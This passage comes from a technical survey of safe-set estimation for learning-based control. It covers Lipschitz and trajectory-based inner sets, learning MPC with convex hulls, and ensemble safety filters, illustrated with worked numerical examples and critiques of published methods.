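where L is a Lipschitz constant of the system under the policy. A larger difference proves that the model error exceeded ε_c at some point. For an unstable system, this requires a very accurate model. With L = 2 and ten steps, the sum is 1,023.

The exploration ends after at most n* rounds, where n* is the largest n with n/(βₙγₙ) ≤ C/ε_c². βₙ sets the width of the error bound, γₙ limits how much information n rounds of data can contain, and C is a constant. Halving ε_c at least quadruples n*. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, the system never breaks a limit, and at the end the controller can safely execute every policy that is truly safe with the margin ε and is connected to the pessimistic policies by a continuous path of policies that are also safe with this margin. Other safe policies may lie beyond a gap of unsafe ones, but no controller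 can discover them without risking a violation.

A second algorithm explores only as far as its task requires. It compares the best reward it can guarantee with the best reward an optimistic policy could achieve under any remaining model. It stops exploring when the difference is so small that more data could not improve its performance by much. The outer approximation is useful here, although it does not guarantee safety.

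The guarantee relies heavily on the region X. A single rule must keep the system in X under every remaining model, with some margin to the edge. In the example with the unknown sign, only {0} is invariant under both signs, and it leaves no room for a margin. Exploration therefore could not begin, even though a careful controller could learn s safely from any state below 0.25. Prajapat and colleagues note that earlier work on safe exploration makes comparable assumptions, and they suggest finding X from sampled models around an equilibrium.

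### From records to an inner set without fitting a model

A Lipschitz constant L can replace the fitted model. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses records of a state xᵢ, an input uᵢ and the resulting velocity vᵢ (the state's rate of change). At another state x, the same input produces a velocity that differs from vᵢ by at most L times the distance between x and xᵢ.

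The *Hamiltonian* H(x, p) is the fastest rate at which the controller can move the state in a direction p, and the Hamilton-Jacobi equation needs it at every cell of the grid. Choi and colleagues replace it with

Ĥ(x, p) = max over i of [ p·vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖‖p‖ ].

This takes the worst velocity that each record allows at x and then picks the best record. Some input does at least this well, so Ĥ is never larger than H. The computed margin is therefore never larger than the true one, and the resulting set is an inner approximation.

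For example, let ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5, so that the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.5. The data contain two records. At x = 0.4, the input −0.5 gives a velocity of −0.1, and at x = −0.4, the input 0.5 gives a velocity of 0.1. If the engineer knows that the Lipschitz constant L is 1, the velocity at 0.5 under the input −0.5 is at most −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so the state cannot rise any further. The same holds in reverse at −0.5, so the two records are enough to find the whole safe set. If the engineer knows only that L is at most 2, the same records prove only that |x| ≤ 0.45 is safe.

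Korda's data-driven method used a Lipschitz constant to restore an outer guarantee and needed samples from the whole constraint set. Here, the constant gives an inner guarantee, which lets the controller collect the data safely. The controller starts in a region that a backup controller can keep safe, runs experiments in the current set, recomputes the set and repeats.

Choi and colleagues simulated this process for the XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt from vertical to forward flight. The state consisted of airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt. After 20 rounds with 430 one-second flights in total, the set covered 51.6 per cent of the true set's volume, and no flight broke a limit. Each round took about 40 minutes on a fast graphics card, so just over seven minutes of flight required more than 13 hours of computation. To reduce computation, the program kept only the 4,294 of 43,000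 records that affected the result. The simulation had only three state variables, and the method still needs a grid.

*Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (Strong, Kashani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for discrete-time systems without inputs. Its program divides the constraint set into boxes and assigns each box to a nearby record. If the whole box lies within a distance r of the recorded state, all its next states lie within Lr of the recorded next state. The program uses this region in place of a model to keep, discard or split boxes, much as Brown and colleagues do, and leaves out any still undecided at the smallest size. Once the boxes stop changing, every remaining box maps into the remaining boxes, so together they form an invariant set.

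In the example x⁺ = 0.5x, suppose the engineer has one record, a move from 0.2 to 0.1. With L = 0.5, the engineer can use it to prove that all of [0, 0.4] maps into [0, 0.2], so [0, 0.4] is invariant. If the engineer knows only that L is at most 2, the next states could lie anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, and this record isn't enough to prove that [0, 0.4] is invariant.

The placement of the records matters as much as their number. In a nonlinear test with two state variables, a constraint set of area 4 and L = 5.728, the best of ten random samples of 10,000 records each gave an invariant set of area 3.286. An earlier method that could choose where to sample found an invariant set of area 3.467 with 2,178 records.

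The worst-case requirements are much higher. With chosen samples and boxes of radius 0.01, the theorem requires more than 40,000 records for the two-variable example. For a system with six variables, each between −1 and 1, it requires more than 6 × 10¹³. The theorem also assumes that the true system has a set whose states all move strictly inwards, the kind of margin Collins found necessary. Strong and colleagues stress that their program often needs far fewer records, because it uses small boxes only where necessary. If it has too few records, it returns an empty set, which is useless but contains no unsafe states.

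### If the true dynamics are not among the models

All these inner sets can contain unsafe states if F(k) does not contain the true dynamics. For example, if a miscalibrated sensor makes the car's brakes look stronger than they are, every remaining model may overestimate their strength, and further tests with the same sensor would not correct the error.

The same can happen with a Lipschitz constant. In the example with ẋ = x + u, an engineer who assumes L = 0.5 would conclude from the two records that |x| ≤ 0.6 is safe, but at 0.6 the state rises at a rate of at least 0.1 whatever the controller does. No amount of data can confirm that a constant is large enough, since the dynamics may be steeper between records, though two records can be enough to rule out one that is too small. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest doubling the steepest slope in the data, which works unless the true function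 is more than twice as steep somewhere else. A larger constant is safer but gives a smaller set. Choi and colleagues estimated the constants for the XV-15 from flight data and acknowledge that a tight value may be difficult to find in advance.

For Gaussian processes, Prajapat and colleagues use an error bound that holds, with a chosen probability, at all states and after all updates at once. This is stronger than a separate 99.7 per cent interval at each state. However, the width of the bound depends on a number B that limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and the engineer has to know B beforehand. They defend this as a standard assumption, which it is, but that doesn't help an engineer choose B for a particular machine.

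Neural networks usually come without any such bound, including the ensembles in the safety filter of Gronauer and colleagues. In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) write that the fundamental assumption of model-based safe learning is that the predictions contain the real transitions with high probability, and that most neural networks rarely meet it in practice. They train their network to output large uncertainty at states without data. They then test the learned controller and safe set at many random states, and keep the previous controller if the test fails. This catches many errors, but it provides only statistical evidence about the sampled states. Because the test relies on the network's own uncertainty estimates, it cannot reveal errors that those estimates don't cover.

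A controller can also check the bound while it runs, as the quadcopter did when it measured the fan's wind. The check is useful only if the system can still return to safety. A quadcopter that first meets a stronger downward wind at the edge of its safe set may already be too low or moving too fast for its motors to keep it safe.

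## From 2016: safe sets built from recorded trajectories

The inner sets above depend on an error bound or a Lipschitz constant that the engineer has to supply. A recorded run can show that a state is safe without either. If a car has driven a lap within its limits and come to rest where it can stay, every state on that lap is safe, because the recorded inputs led from that state to the end without a violation. The run has to be complete, since a log that stops early doesn't show whether the car later broke a limit. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, used this observation to design a controller for tasks that repeat from the same start, such as laps of a race track.

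### Planning back to a recorded state

*Model predictive control* plans inputs for the next N steps, applies the first one and then plans again. A plan can stay within every limit for N steps and still end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a *terminal set* of safe states. Rosolia and Borrelli use the states recorded during completed runs as the terminal set.

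Suppose the current plan ends at a recorded state. One step later, the controller can reuse the remaining N − 1 steps of that plan and append the input recorded at the end state. That input leads to the next recorded state. So if a valid plan exists once, one exists at every later step. This assumes the model predicts the real next state exactly.

The set grows with each run because the controller adds the new states and never removes old ones. This also solves a problem that Derajić raises for terminal sets that change over time. Even if each set is invariant, a plan that was valid for one set may be invalid for the next unless the two sets are compatible. When the new set contains the old one, every old plan still ends in the terminal set.

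The method needs one completed run to start. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest following a path at very low speed. The controller then picks the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes the recorded cost of finishing the task from the plan's end state. They prove that no run has a higher cost than the one before it. In one simulation, a car had to get around an elliptical obstacle and stop 54 units from its start. The first run took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control* (2016) defines the same kind of set for a vehicle model with six state variables, using all laps that reached the finish line.

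Individual recorded states are hard to use as targets, however. Each plan must end exactly at one of them, so the program must make a yes-or-no choice for each record. In a test on a double integrator, the number of records rose from 62 to 182, and the computation took two hours to converge.

### Filling the space between the records

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) showed that for linear systems with convex limits, the hull of the recorded states can replace the states themselves. This cut the two hours to 40 seconds.

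The proof is short. Let the records be states xᵢ with inputs uᵢ and next states xᵢ⁺, and let x be any state in the hull. Then x = Σλᵢxᵢ for some non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Mix the recorded inputs with the same weights, u = Σλᵢuᵢ. This input is admissible because the set of admissible inputs is convex, and

Ax + Bu = Σλᵢ(Axᵢ + Buᵢ) = Σλᵢxᵢ⁺.

The next state is therefore a weighted average of recorded next states. If these all lie in the hull, as they do for completed runs, their average does too. The hull also lies within the state limits because the limits are convex, so it is control invariant.

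The proof doesn't use the values of A and B, so a controller that knows only that the system is linear can stay in the hull by mixing recorded inputs. In the earlier system x⁺ = 2x + u, suppose that an input of −0.5 keeps the state at 0.5 in one record, and an input of 0.5 keeps it at −0.5 in another. Weighting these two states by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a state of 0.4. Applying the same weights to the inputs gives −0.4, which keeps the state at 0.4.

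Planning does need the model. If the fitted coefficient is 1.9 instead of 2, a planner at state 0.4 will accept the input −0.26, because it predicts a next state of 0.5, on the edge of the hull. The real next state is 0.54, so the system leaves the hull even though the hull is exactly the safe set.

### The double integrator again

Amine and colleagues use a double integrator with limits of 15 on position, 10 on speed and 5 on the input. Its exact safe set has an area of 475. Suppose the records contain six of its safe states, written as (position, speed): ±(12, 0), ±(5, 5) and ±(−10, 8). The convex hull of these states has an area of 246, or 52 per cent of the safe set.

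| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 0 | (12, 0) |
| (5, 5) | −5 | (10, 0) |
| (−10, 8) | −5 | (−2, 3) |
| (8, 6) | −5 | (14, 1) |

The next states in the top three rows lie in the hull, and so do those of the mirror-image states, so this hull is control invariant. For example, the state (0, 6) is two thirds of (5, 5) plus one third of (−10, 8). Mixing the inputs in the same proportions gives −5, and the next state is (6, 1), the same mixture of (10, 0) and (−2, 3).

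Adding ±(8, 6) raises the area to 292, or 61 per cent. The larger hull is still an inner approximation, because any weighted average of safe states is also safe. Each safe state has an endless sequence of inputs that never breaks the limits, and averaging those sequences with the same weights gives a sequence that works for the average state. But the larger hull is not control invariant, because the next position from (8, 6) is 14 whatever the input, and no state in the hull has a position above 12.

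Adding the rest of the run makes the hull control invariant again. From (14, 1), an input of −1 brings the system to rest at (15, 0), where it can stay. With these two states and their mirror images, the hull has an area of 335, or 71 per cent of the safe set. Recording a single safe state enlarges the hull, but only the states that follow it show how the controller can keep the system inside the hull.

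### Enlarging the terminal set of a safety filter

A safety filter can collect such trajectories while another controller does the task. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that receives a proposed input and looks for an N-step plan that respects all limits and ends in the terminal set. The plan's first input must be as close as possible to the proposed input.

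Schoellig and colleagues note that the terminal set can start as a very small invariant set around one operating point, because the planning horizon enlarges the region that a filter can certify. A larger terminal set usually enlarges that region further, and Wabersich and Zeilinger give two ways to obtain one from the filter's solutions.

The simpler way takes the convex hull of all *certified states*, the measured states at which the filter found a plan. If the planning problem is convex, the states with a plan form a convex set, so every state in the hull has a plan to the old terminal set and is safe. As with ±(8, 6), this hull may not be invariant, so the filter may fail to find a new plan at the next step. In that case, it follows the rest of its last plan and then the terminal set's controller.

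The other way also includes the states along each plan. If the terminal set starts as the single state 0, the hull of the planned states is invariant under the model, and the filter can find a new plan at every step. In the example, this means adding (14, 1) and (15, 0).

Both versions allow for disturbances and model errors up to a known bound. A feedback rule keeps the real state within a small region Ω around the planned one, and the filter plans within limits tightened by the size of Ω. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a mass on a damped spring, with model parameters off by 20 per cent, and computed Ω from 600 measured transitions. The theorem behind this step limits, at a chosen confidence level, the probability that a further disturbance violates the condition for Ω, so the resulting guarantee is probabilistic. After 115 steps, the terminal set covered a large part of the allowed states.

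The hull also explicitly describes part of the filter's safe set, which the filter defines only implicitly, by whether it can find a plan. A learning controller can use this description to measure how close the system is to the edge, which helps avoid constant switching between the controller's inputs and the filter's corrections.

### Nonlinear dynamics and pillars

With nonlinear dynamics, a mixture of states and inputs no longer leads to the same mixture of next states. In the system x⁺ = 3x² − 2, with the constraint |x| ≤ 1 and no input, the state 1 stays where it is and −1 moves to 1, so both are safe. Their convex hull is the whole constraint set, which includes the state 0. By the averaging argument, 0 should also move to 1, but it moves to −2, which violates the constraint.

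Non-convex limits break a different step of the proof. For example, a robot with the linear dynamics x⁺ = x + u might move in a plane with a round pillar of radius 1 at the origin. The robot can stand still at (−2, 0) and at (2, 0), so both states are safe, but the point halfway between them is the centre of the pillar. The limits exclude that point, even though the dynamics would let the robot stay there. A single run that curves around a pillar can have the same problem, because its convex hull contains the straight lines between its points.

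In both cases, the recorded states remain safe, but the states that the hull adds may not be. The hull can also miss safe states, so it is neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the safe set. An engineer can build a separate hull on each side of the pillar, but the planner then has to choose between them, which brings back the yes-or-no variables. For mildly nonlinear dynamics, the engineer can treat the deviation from a linear model as a disturbance, as Wabersich and Zeilinger do. This works if the bound on the disturbance is small enough to leave some room within the tightened limits.

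### How fast the hull fills the safe set

When n independent points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional convex body with a smooth boundary, their convex hull misses an expected volume of order n^(−2/(d+1)) (Brunel, 2013, *A universal deviation inequality for random polytopes*). Halving the missing share therefore takes 2^((d+1)/2) times as many points.

| State variables | Data needed to halve the missing share | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
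|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times as much | 32 times |
| 4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 6 | 11 times | about 3,200 times |
| 12 | 90 times | about 3.2 million times |

These factors describe the trend for large n. The double integrator's safe set has corners, and *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric* (2015) notes that the hull fills polytopes and smooth bodies at different rates. According to *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* (2017), Groemer proved that, among bodies of equal volume, the hull covers the least on average when the body is an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid is smooth, so the rate for smooth bodies is a worst case for polytopes too.

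Placing the points well helps, but the number needed still grows quickly with dimension. The calculations in *Best and random approximation of a convex body by a polytope* (2021) suggest that a hull with N corners can have an error of order N^(−2/(d−1)). At that rate, halving the error takes 1.4 times as many corners in two dimensions and 45 times as many in twelve.

Recorded trajectories are usually much worse than independent uniform points for approximating the safe set. Consecutive states lie close together, so a thousand of them may contain little more information than a few dozen independent ones. A controller that performs its task well also follows nearly the same trajectory on each run. In the 2016 double-integrator test, each later run added 15 records, but the last two runs differed by less than 10⁻¹⁰ at every step, so the last one added practically nothing to the hull.

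A recorded point enlarges the hull only if it lies outside the hull, and a cautious controller rarely drives the system there. Sampling the safe set uniformly would require already knowing the set. *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities* extends the theory to unevenly distributed points but still assumes the points are independent.

### What the hull costs to compute

Describing a hull by its faces can be impractical in high dimensions. The number of faces of a hull of n points in d dimensions can grow as n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. A hull of 1,000 points has at most 1,000 edges in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ faces in twelve.

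A controller can test whether a state x is in the hull without computing the hull's faces. It looks for non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy Σλᵢxᵢ = x, where the xᵢ are the recorded states. This is a linear program with one unknown per record and d + 1 equations, where d is the dimension of the state, so 1,000 records in twelve dimensions give 1,000 unknowns and 13 equations. In the planning problem, the weights become additional unknowns, and the problem stays convex. Rosolia and Borrelli solve it as a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

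The program can drop records that are not corners of the hull, but this saves less as the dimension rises. *Best and random approximation of a convex body by a polytope* gives an expected number of corners of order N^((d−1)/(d+1)) for N random points in d dimensions. At that rate, a thousand times as many points produce 10 times as many corners in two dimensions and about 345 times as many in twelve.

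With nonlinear dynamics, the hull test is still a linear program, but the planning problem is no longer convex, as Schoellig and colleagues point out for safety filters in general. A solver may therefore fail to find a plan even when one exists.

### When disturbances move the state

A recorded run contains only the disturbances that happened to occur. Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, therefore take, for each time step, all the states the system could reach under any allowed disturbance. They prove that the hull of these reachable sets is robustly control invariant. The exact sets take a lot of computation, so in practice they use the hulls of states from simulated runs with random disturbances, and they state that the resulting set is not invariant.

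For example, the interval |x| ≤ 0.2 is invariant for the system x⁺ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. Random runs starting near 0 almost never get close to 0.2, because that would take a long series of nearly maximal disturbances in the same direction. If the largest recorded value is 0.17, a disturbance of 0.1 moves the state from there to 0.185, outside the sampled hull.

Rosolia and Borrelli measured how often this happens for a double integrator with disturbances of up to 0.1 in each variable. They built the set from simulated runs and then simulated 1,000 more. About 3.6 per cent of states left the set built from 100 runs, and about 0.3 per cent left the set built from 1,000.

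The system can leave the sampled set without breaking a limit. In this test, the sampled set lay inside the exact one, so a state just outside it was usually still safe. But the next controller uses the sampled set as its terminal set, so once the system leaves it, the proof that a plan always exists no longer applies. In 2019 Rosolia and Borrelli left for future work a bound on the probability of leaving the set as a function of the number of runs.

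It is hard to make up for a poor terminal set with a longer horizon, because the planner has to account for every combination of extreme disturbances. With two disturbed variables, there are four extremes per step, so the three-step horizon used in the test gives 64 combinations, and a ten-step horizon gives more than a million. To make the terminal set grow, each run in the experiment started as far from the origin as the current controller could handle. The starting distance rose from 2.00 in the first run to 5.46, 6.86, 9.35 and finally 9.90, just short of the limit of 10.

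Other methods keep the guarantee without relying only on sampled disturbances. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) constructs a hull that is robustly invariant for linear systems and uses the stored inputs to derive policies that keep the system in it. Wabersich and Zeilinger's second version takes the hull of planned states, which contain no disturbances, and adds the region Ω to cover the disturbances.

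### Beyond linear systems, 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses hulls where the proof does not apply. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026), accepted in October 2025 and co-authored by Rosolia, treats nonlinear systems with random disturbances and general state limits. Its terminal set is the hull of all states from successful runs. The controller simulates many random input sequences in parallel on a graphics processor and combines them, giving more weight to those with lower objective values.

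This kind of planner cannot enforce limits directly, so the controller adds penalties for breaking a state limit and for ending outside the hull. It tries several penalty strengths at once and picks the result with the lowest objective value among those that respect both conditions. If none does, it picks the one with the smallest violation, so ending inside the hull is not a hard constraint. The controller ran at more than 100 updates per second on a small off-road vehicle, and Zang and colleagues report that it satisfied the constraints in simulations and on hardware. These results don't establish safety beyond those tests, because the hull may contain unsafe states when the dynamics are nonlinear or the limits are non-convex. Hulls used with a neural-network model, as in the work of Gronauer and colleagues, have the same limitation.

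*Vehicle Drift Emergence* (Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated race car near the limit of its tyres' grip. They form a local hull from 16 neighbouring states on each of two earlier laps. A local hull is less likely to average very different manoeuvres, but it moves with the car, so a plan that ended in one hull may not end in the next.

On a slippery track, the lap time fell from 49.95 seconds on lap 3 to 25.50 seconds on lap 12, and from lap 11 the car drifted through corners although its objective did not include drifting. The controller and the simulated car used the same equations, so the test did not involve model error. Zhao and colleagues call their safe set empirical and do not claim that every point in the hull is control invariant.

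## 2024: estimating the safe set from certified states during reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller tries out inputs and learns which ones earn the most reward. Without supervision, it also tries inputs that break limits. Gronauer and colleagues put a safety filter between the controller and the system, and enlarge the filter's terminal set during training. Their method, Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification, uses the convex hull of certified states, as in the linear filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, but with neural networks that are repeatedly retrained. They call the hull an "outer approximation" of the safe set, although their safety argument holds only if the hull is an inner approximation.

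### Predicting the error as well as the next state

The method starts with data from a backup controller, 8,000 recorded steps in each test. For a simulated drone with twelve state variables, this controller only had to fly from the ground to a height of one metre. The program then trains an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that all learn to predict the same thing. For a state x and an input u, each network outputs a predicted next state m and a covariance matrix S, which describes how large the error in m is likely to be. Training minimises

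(x⁺ − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x⁺ − m) + log det S

over the recorded next states x⁺. The first term is large when m misses by more than S suggests. The second grows with S, so a network cannot lower the total just by predicting huge errors everywhere.

The filter assumes that the real next state lies in the ellipsoid of all states y with (y − m)ᵀS⁻¹(y − m) ≤ 1. This is optimistic, because if the errors follow a normal distribution with covariance S, the ellipsoid contains the next state 68 per cent of the time for one state variable, 39 per cent for two, and about once in 70,000 steps for twelve. The published formulas do not enlarge the ellipsoid. Most states that fall outside it do no harm, because the state is usually far from any limit, but they make it hard to treat the ellipsoid as a worst case.

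To look N steps ahead, the program plans inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1}, from which each network predicts states z₁, …, z_N. A feedback rule u = v + K(x − z) pushes the real state back towards the planned one. If A and B are the network's derivatives with respect to state and input, one step multiplies the current error by F = A + BK. The next ellipsoid has to cover the sum of this multiplied error and the new prediction error. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the program uses a slightly larger ellipsoid that contains the sum. These ellipsoids form a *tube* around the plan.

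For x⁺ = 2x + u with a prediction error of up to 0.02 per step, the tube without feedback has radii 0.02, 0.06, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.62, so after five steps it is wider than the safe set. With K = −1.5, F is 0.5, and the radii start at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.035 and never exceed 0.04. The feedback may need an input of up to 0.06, so the planned inputs have to stay within 0.44 instead of 0.5. Gronauer and colleagues set all entries of K to 0.5 in every test. In this example, K = 0.5 would multiply the error by 2.5 at each step. They expect that tuning K for each system would reduce the number of violations, but did not try it.

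### The optimisation and the fallback

At each time step, the filter receives the learner's proposed input u and looks for the plan whose first input v₀ is closest to u. All networks use the same planned inputs, but each has its own tube. Every tube must stay within the limits and end in the terminal set, and every planned input must leave room for the feedback.

Suppose there is no noise and two networks have learned the coefficients 1.9 and 2.1 for x⁺ = 2x + u. The state is 0.4, the terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.45, the horizon is two steps and the learner proposes an input of −0.28. The network with 1.9 predicts a next state of 0.48, from which full force brings the state back to 0.41, inside the terminal set. The network with 2.1 predicts 0.56, from which the state rises to 0.68 even under full force. The filter therefore changes the input to −0.388, the smallest correction for which both networks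 predict that the state can reach the terminal set within two steps. The real state moves to 0.41, well inside the safe set.

If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last one. The safety argument is by induction. At the start, the backup controller can keep the system safe. At every later step, either the filter finds a new plan or the old one still leads to the terminal set, where the backup controller can take over.

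This argument requires the starting states and the terminal set to lie in the safe set, and both must be convex. The disturbances must be bounded, and the dynamics must have a Lipschitz constant. At each planned step, the real state must lie in at least one network's ellipsoid or between the ellipsoids. Convexity matters in the second case because a state between several tubes could otherwise fall in a dent or gap in the terminal set.

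The published algorithm also differs from the argument in what it does when a plan runs out. After N failures in a row, it turns the hard limits into heavy penalties and applies the plan with the lowest total, which may break a limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter instead switches to the terminal set's own controller.

### The hull and the loop that enlarges it

Each record contains the state, the applied input, the next state and a label that says whether the filter found a plan, which the paper calls "feasible". At the start of each *epoch*, or round of training, the program retrains the networks and computes

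S̃ = conv{ xₜ : the filter found a plan at xₜ },

where conv is the convex hull. In epoch j, the terminal set is the estimate S̃ from epoch j − δ, where δ is a fixed delay. Training begins with the hull of the recorded starting states as the terminal set.

The terminal set has to grow because every plan must end in it, which keeps the controller within N steps of it. A larger hull gives a larger terminal set, so the filter can certify states further out, and adding those states enlarges the hull again.

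This can work well for the braking car. Its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², but its backup controller uses only 2 m/s² and needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the terminal set initially contains all states from which the backup controller can stop in time, and the filter plans two steps of one second each. If the car starts at 20 m/s with 55 m left, two seconds of full braking bring it to 10 m/s with 25 m left, which is just enough for the backup controller to stop. The filter therefore certifies distances down to 55 m at 20 m/s. Once the certified states form the new terminal set, a plan can start with 40 m left, because it ends at 10 m/s with 10 m left, where two more seconds of full braking stop the car. After two updates, the set reaches the true limit of 40 m at 20 m/s, provided that the car has visited the necessary states.

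Gronauer and colleagues claim that, under their assumptions, the filter itself becomes a safe backup controller. This is true in the example. The original backup controller still cannot stop from 40 m, but a controller that first brakes fully and then hands over to it can, so the set that the available controller can keep safe grows with the hull. To use this stronger controller, the program has to store the earlier terminal sets and plan back through them one by one, from the newest to the region of the original backup controller. The published algorithm does not do this when planning fails.

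### Outer approximation of what?

The hull contains every certified state, so it is an outer approximation of the certified states. It may not contain the whole safe set, because it leaves out all safe states beyond the region where the filter has found plans. At the start of training, it usually leaves out most of the safe states.

An outer approximation would also be unsuitable as a terminal set. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) allows the terminal set to be a "possibly conservative set of states for which a safe controller is known", which describes an inner approximation. If the terminal set extended beyond the safe set, a plan could end in a state from which failure is certain, such as 0.51 in x⁺ = 2x + u.

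If the safe set is convex and every certificate is right, the hull lies inside the safe set. The braking car's safe set is convex because the minimum distance v²/(2a) is a convex function of speed. Gronauer and colleagues do not show that either condition holds for their systems. Instead, they assume that the terminal set lies inside the safe set, which a method for estimating the safe set would need to establish. With nonlinear dynamics or non-convex limits, the hull can contain unsafe states even when every certificate is right, as with the robot and the pillar.

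The hull may also leave out some state variables. To save computation, Gronauer and colleagues limited the constrained state variables to two, for instance position and velocity. If the hull covers only those two, it doesn't restrict the others. In their cart-pole task, where a cart balances a pole, the limits apply to the cart's position and the pole's angle. A motionless pole leaning five degrees would then count the same as one leaning five degrees and falling fast, although the controller may be able to save only the motionless one.

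So S̃ is an inner approximation under favourable conditions, and otherwise neither an inner nor an outer one.

### Certificates that outlast the model

A certificate can be wrong if the filter's networks were inaccurate when it issued the label. Suppose all five networks have learned the coefficient 1.9 instead of 2, and the terminal set is again |x| ≤ 0.45. At 0.4, the filter now accepts the input −0.28 because every network predicts a next state of 0.48. The real next state is 0.52. The filter finds another plan from there, with predicted states 0.49 and 0.43, and labels 0.52 as feasible. But 0.52 is outside the safe set, and the run ends with a violation.

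Training the networks on this run corrects the coefficient to 2, but the label stays in the records. The formula includes no check of old labels against the new model, so the hull can only grow. It also doesn't account for the violation that followed. Rosolia and Borrelli's terminal sets contain only states from completed runs, so this run would not have added the state 0.52 to them.

The false certificate causes a problem later, once 0.52 is part of the terminal set. The filter then accepts a move to 0.505 because the model, which is now correct, predicts that the state can go on to 0.51 and then 0.52. This plan ends in the terminal set as required, but from there no input can prevent another violation. Better data cannot fix this error, because it is now in the terminal set rather than the model.

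The delay δ is meant to prevent *model exploitation*, in which the planner finds plans that work only because the model is wrong. It slows the growth of the terminal set, giving the program more time to collect data near the edge before the system goes further. With a terminal set of |x| ≤ 0.3, for example, the same networks with the coefficient 1.9 would let the state move from 0.4 to about 0.46 at most. This is still safe, and the observed step is enough to correct the coefficient before the state gets beyond 0.5.

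Gronauer and colleagues point out that growing the terminal set too slowly is also a problem, because new data should come from regions where the predictions are still uncertain. In the cart-pole test, training lasted 50 epochs and a certified state could enlarge the terminal set only after a 20-epoch delay, so the cycle of certifying states and enlarging the set could repeat only about twice. The delay also never removes a label. If 0.52 enters the records in epoch 10, it enters the terminal set around epoch 30, whatever the networks have learned in the meantime.

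### Keeping old certificates valid, or checking them again

*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) had already solved this problem for linear systems with unknown parameters. Its filter certifies a state only if the filter's plan from that state works for every parameter value in Θ, the set of values that still fit the data. New data can only shrink Θ, so a certified state stays certified.

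In the example, let the terminal set be |x| ≤ 0.3 and the horizon two steps. If the coefficient lies between 1.8 and 2.2, the filter can certify states up to 0.39. It would not certify 0.52, because the coefficient might be 2.2. Once the range narrows to between 1.9 and 2.1, the filter can certify states up to 0.42, and everything it certified before stays certified.

Didier and colleagues prove that the hull of the certified states (more precisely, of the small sets from which the filter's tubes start) can be added to the terminal set without making it unsafe. The proof requires that the planning problem is convex and that the initial Θ contains the true parameters. Some statistical methods produce a new parameter range that is not contained in the old one, in which case the filter keeps the old range until it gets one that is. Didier and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to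 16 state variables.

This approach doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because retraining a network changes its predictions everywhere, with no guarantee that they improve at every state.

A program could instead recheck its old labels after each retraining. Under the corrected model, the state can rise from 0.52 only to 0.58 in two steps, so the program would remove that label. One pass may not be enough. From 0.504, the state reaches 0.516 in two steps, so a false certificate there survives as long as 0.52 is in the terminal set and fails only in the next pass, after 0.52 has been removed. The program would therefore have to repeat the check until no more labels change. This is the old predecessor recursion applied to the records instead of the constraint set. It requires solving one planning problem per record in each pass, which adds a lot of computation when planning is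 the slowest part of training.

### Staying where the networks agree

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, call the 2024 method heuristic, because its tubes may pass through regions where the networks know too little. Their filter, UPSi, separates two kinds of uncertainty. The noise variance is the randomness that would remain with unlimited data, and the filter estimates it from the networks' own covariance outputs. The disagreement variance measures how far the networks' predictions lie from one another. For a single state variable, the filter computes

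noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance),

and for several it uses an average of such ratios. The ratio is 1 if the networks agree and close to 0 if they disagree strongly. A plan is acceptable only if the ratio stays above a threshold throughout the tube.

For two networks with coefficients 1.9 and 2.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ratio is 0.96 at x = 0.02 but only 0.06 at x = 0.4. The filter would keep the system near zero until the networks had learned more. If both networks had learned 1.9, they would agree everywhere, and the ratio would be 1 even at 0.52. UPSi's theory excludes this case by assuming that the average prediction is right wherever the ratio is high.

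Frauenknecht and colleagues also correct the tube's width. Tracking the error with derivatives alone ignores the curvature of the dynamics and makes the tube systematically too narrow, so they add a bound on the error this leaves out. In a cart-pole test where the necessary constants were known, all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted tube.

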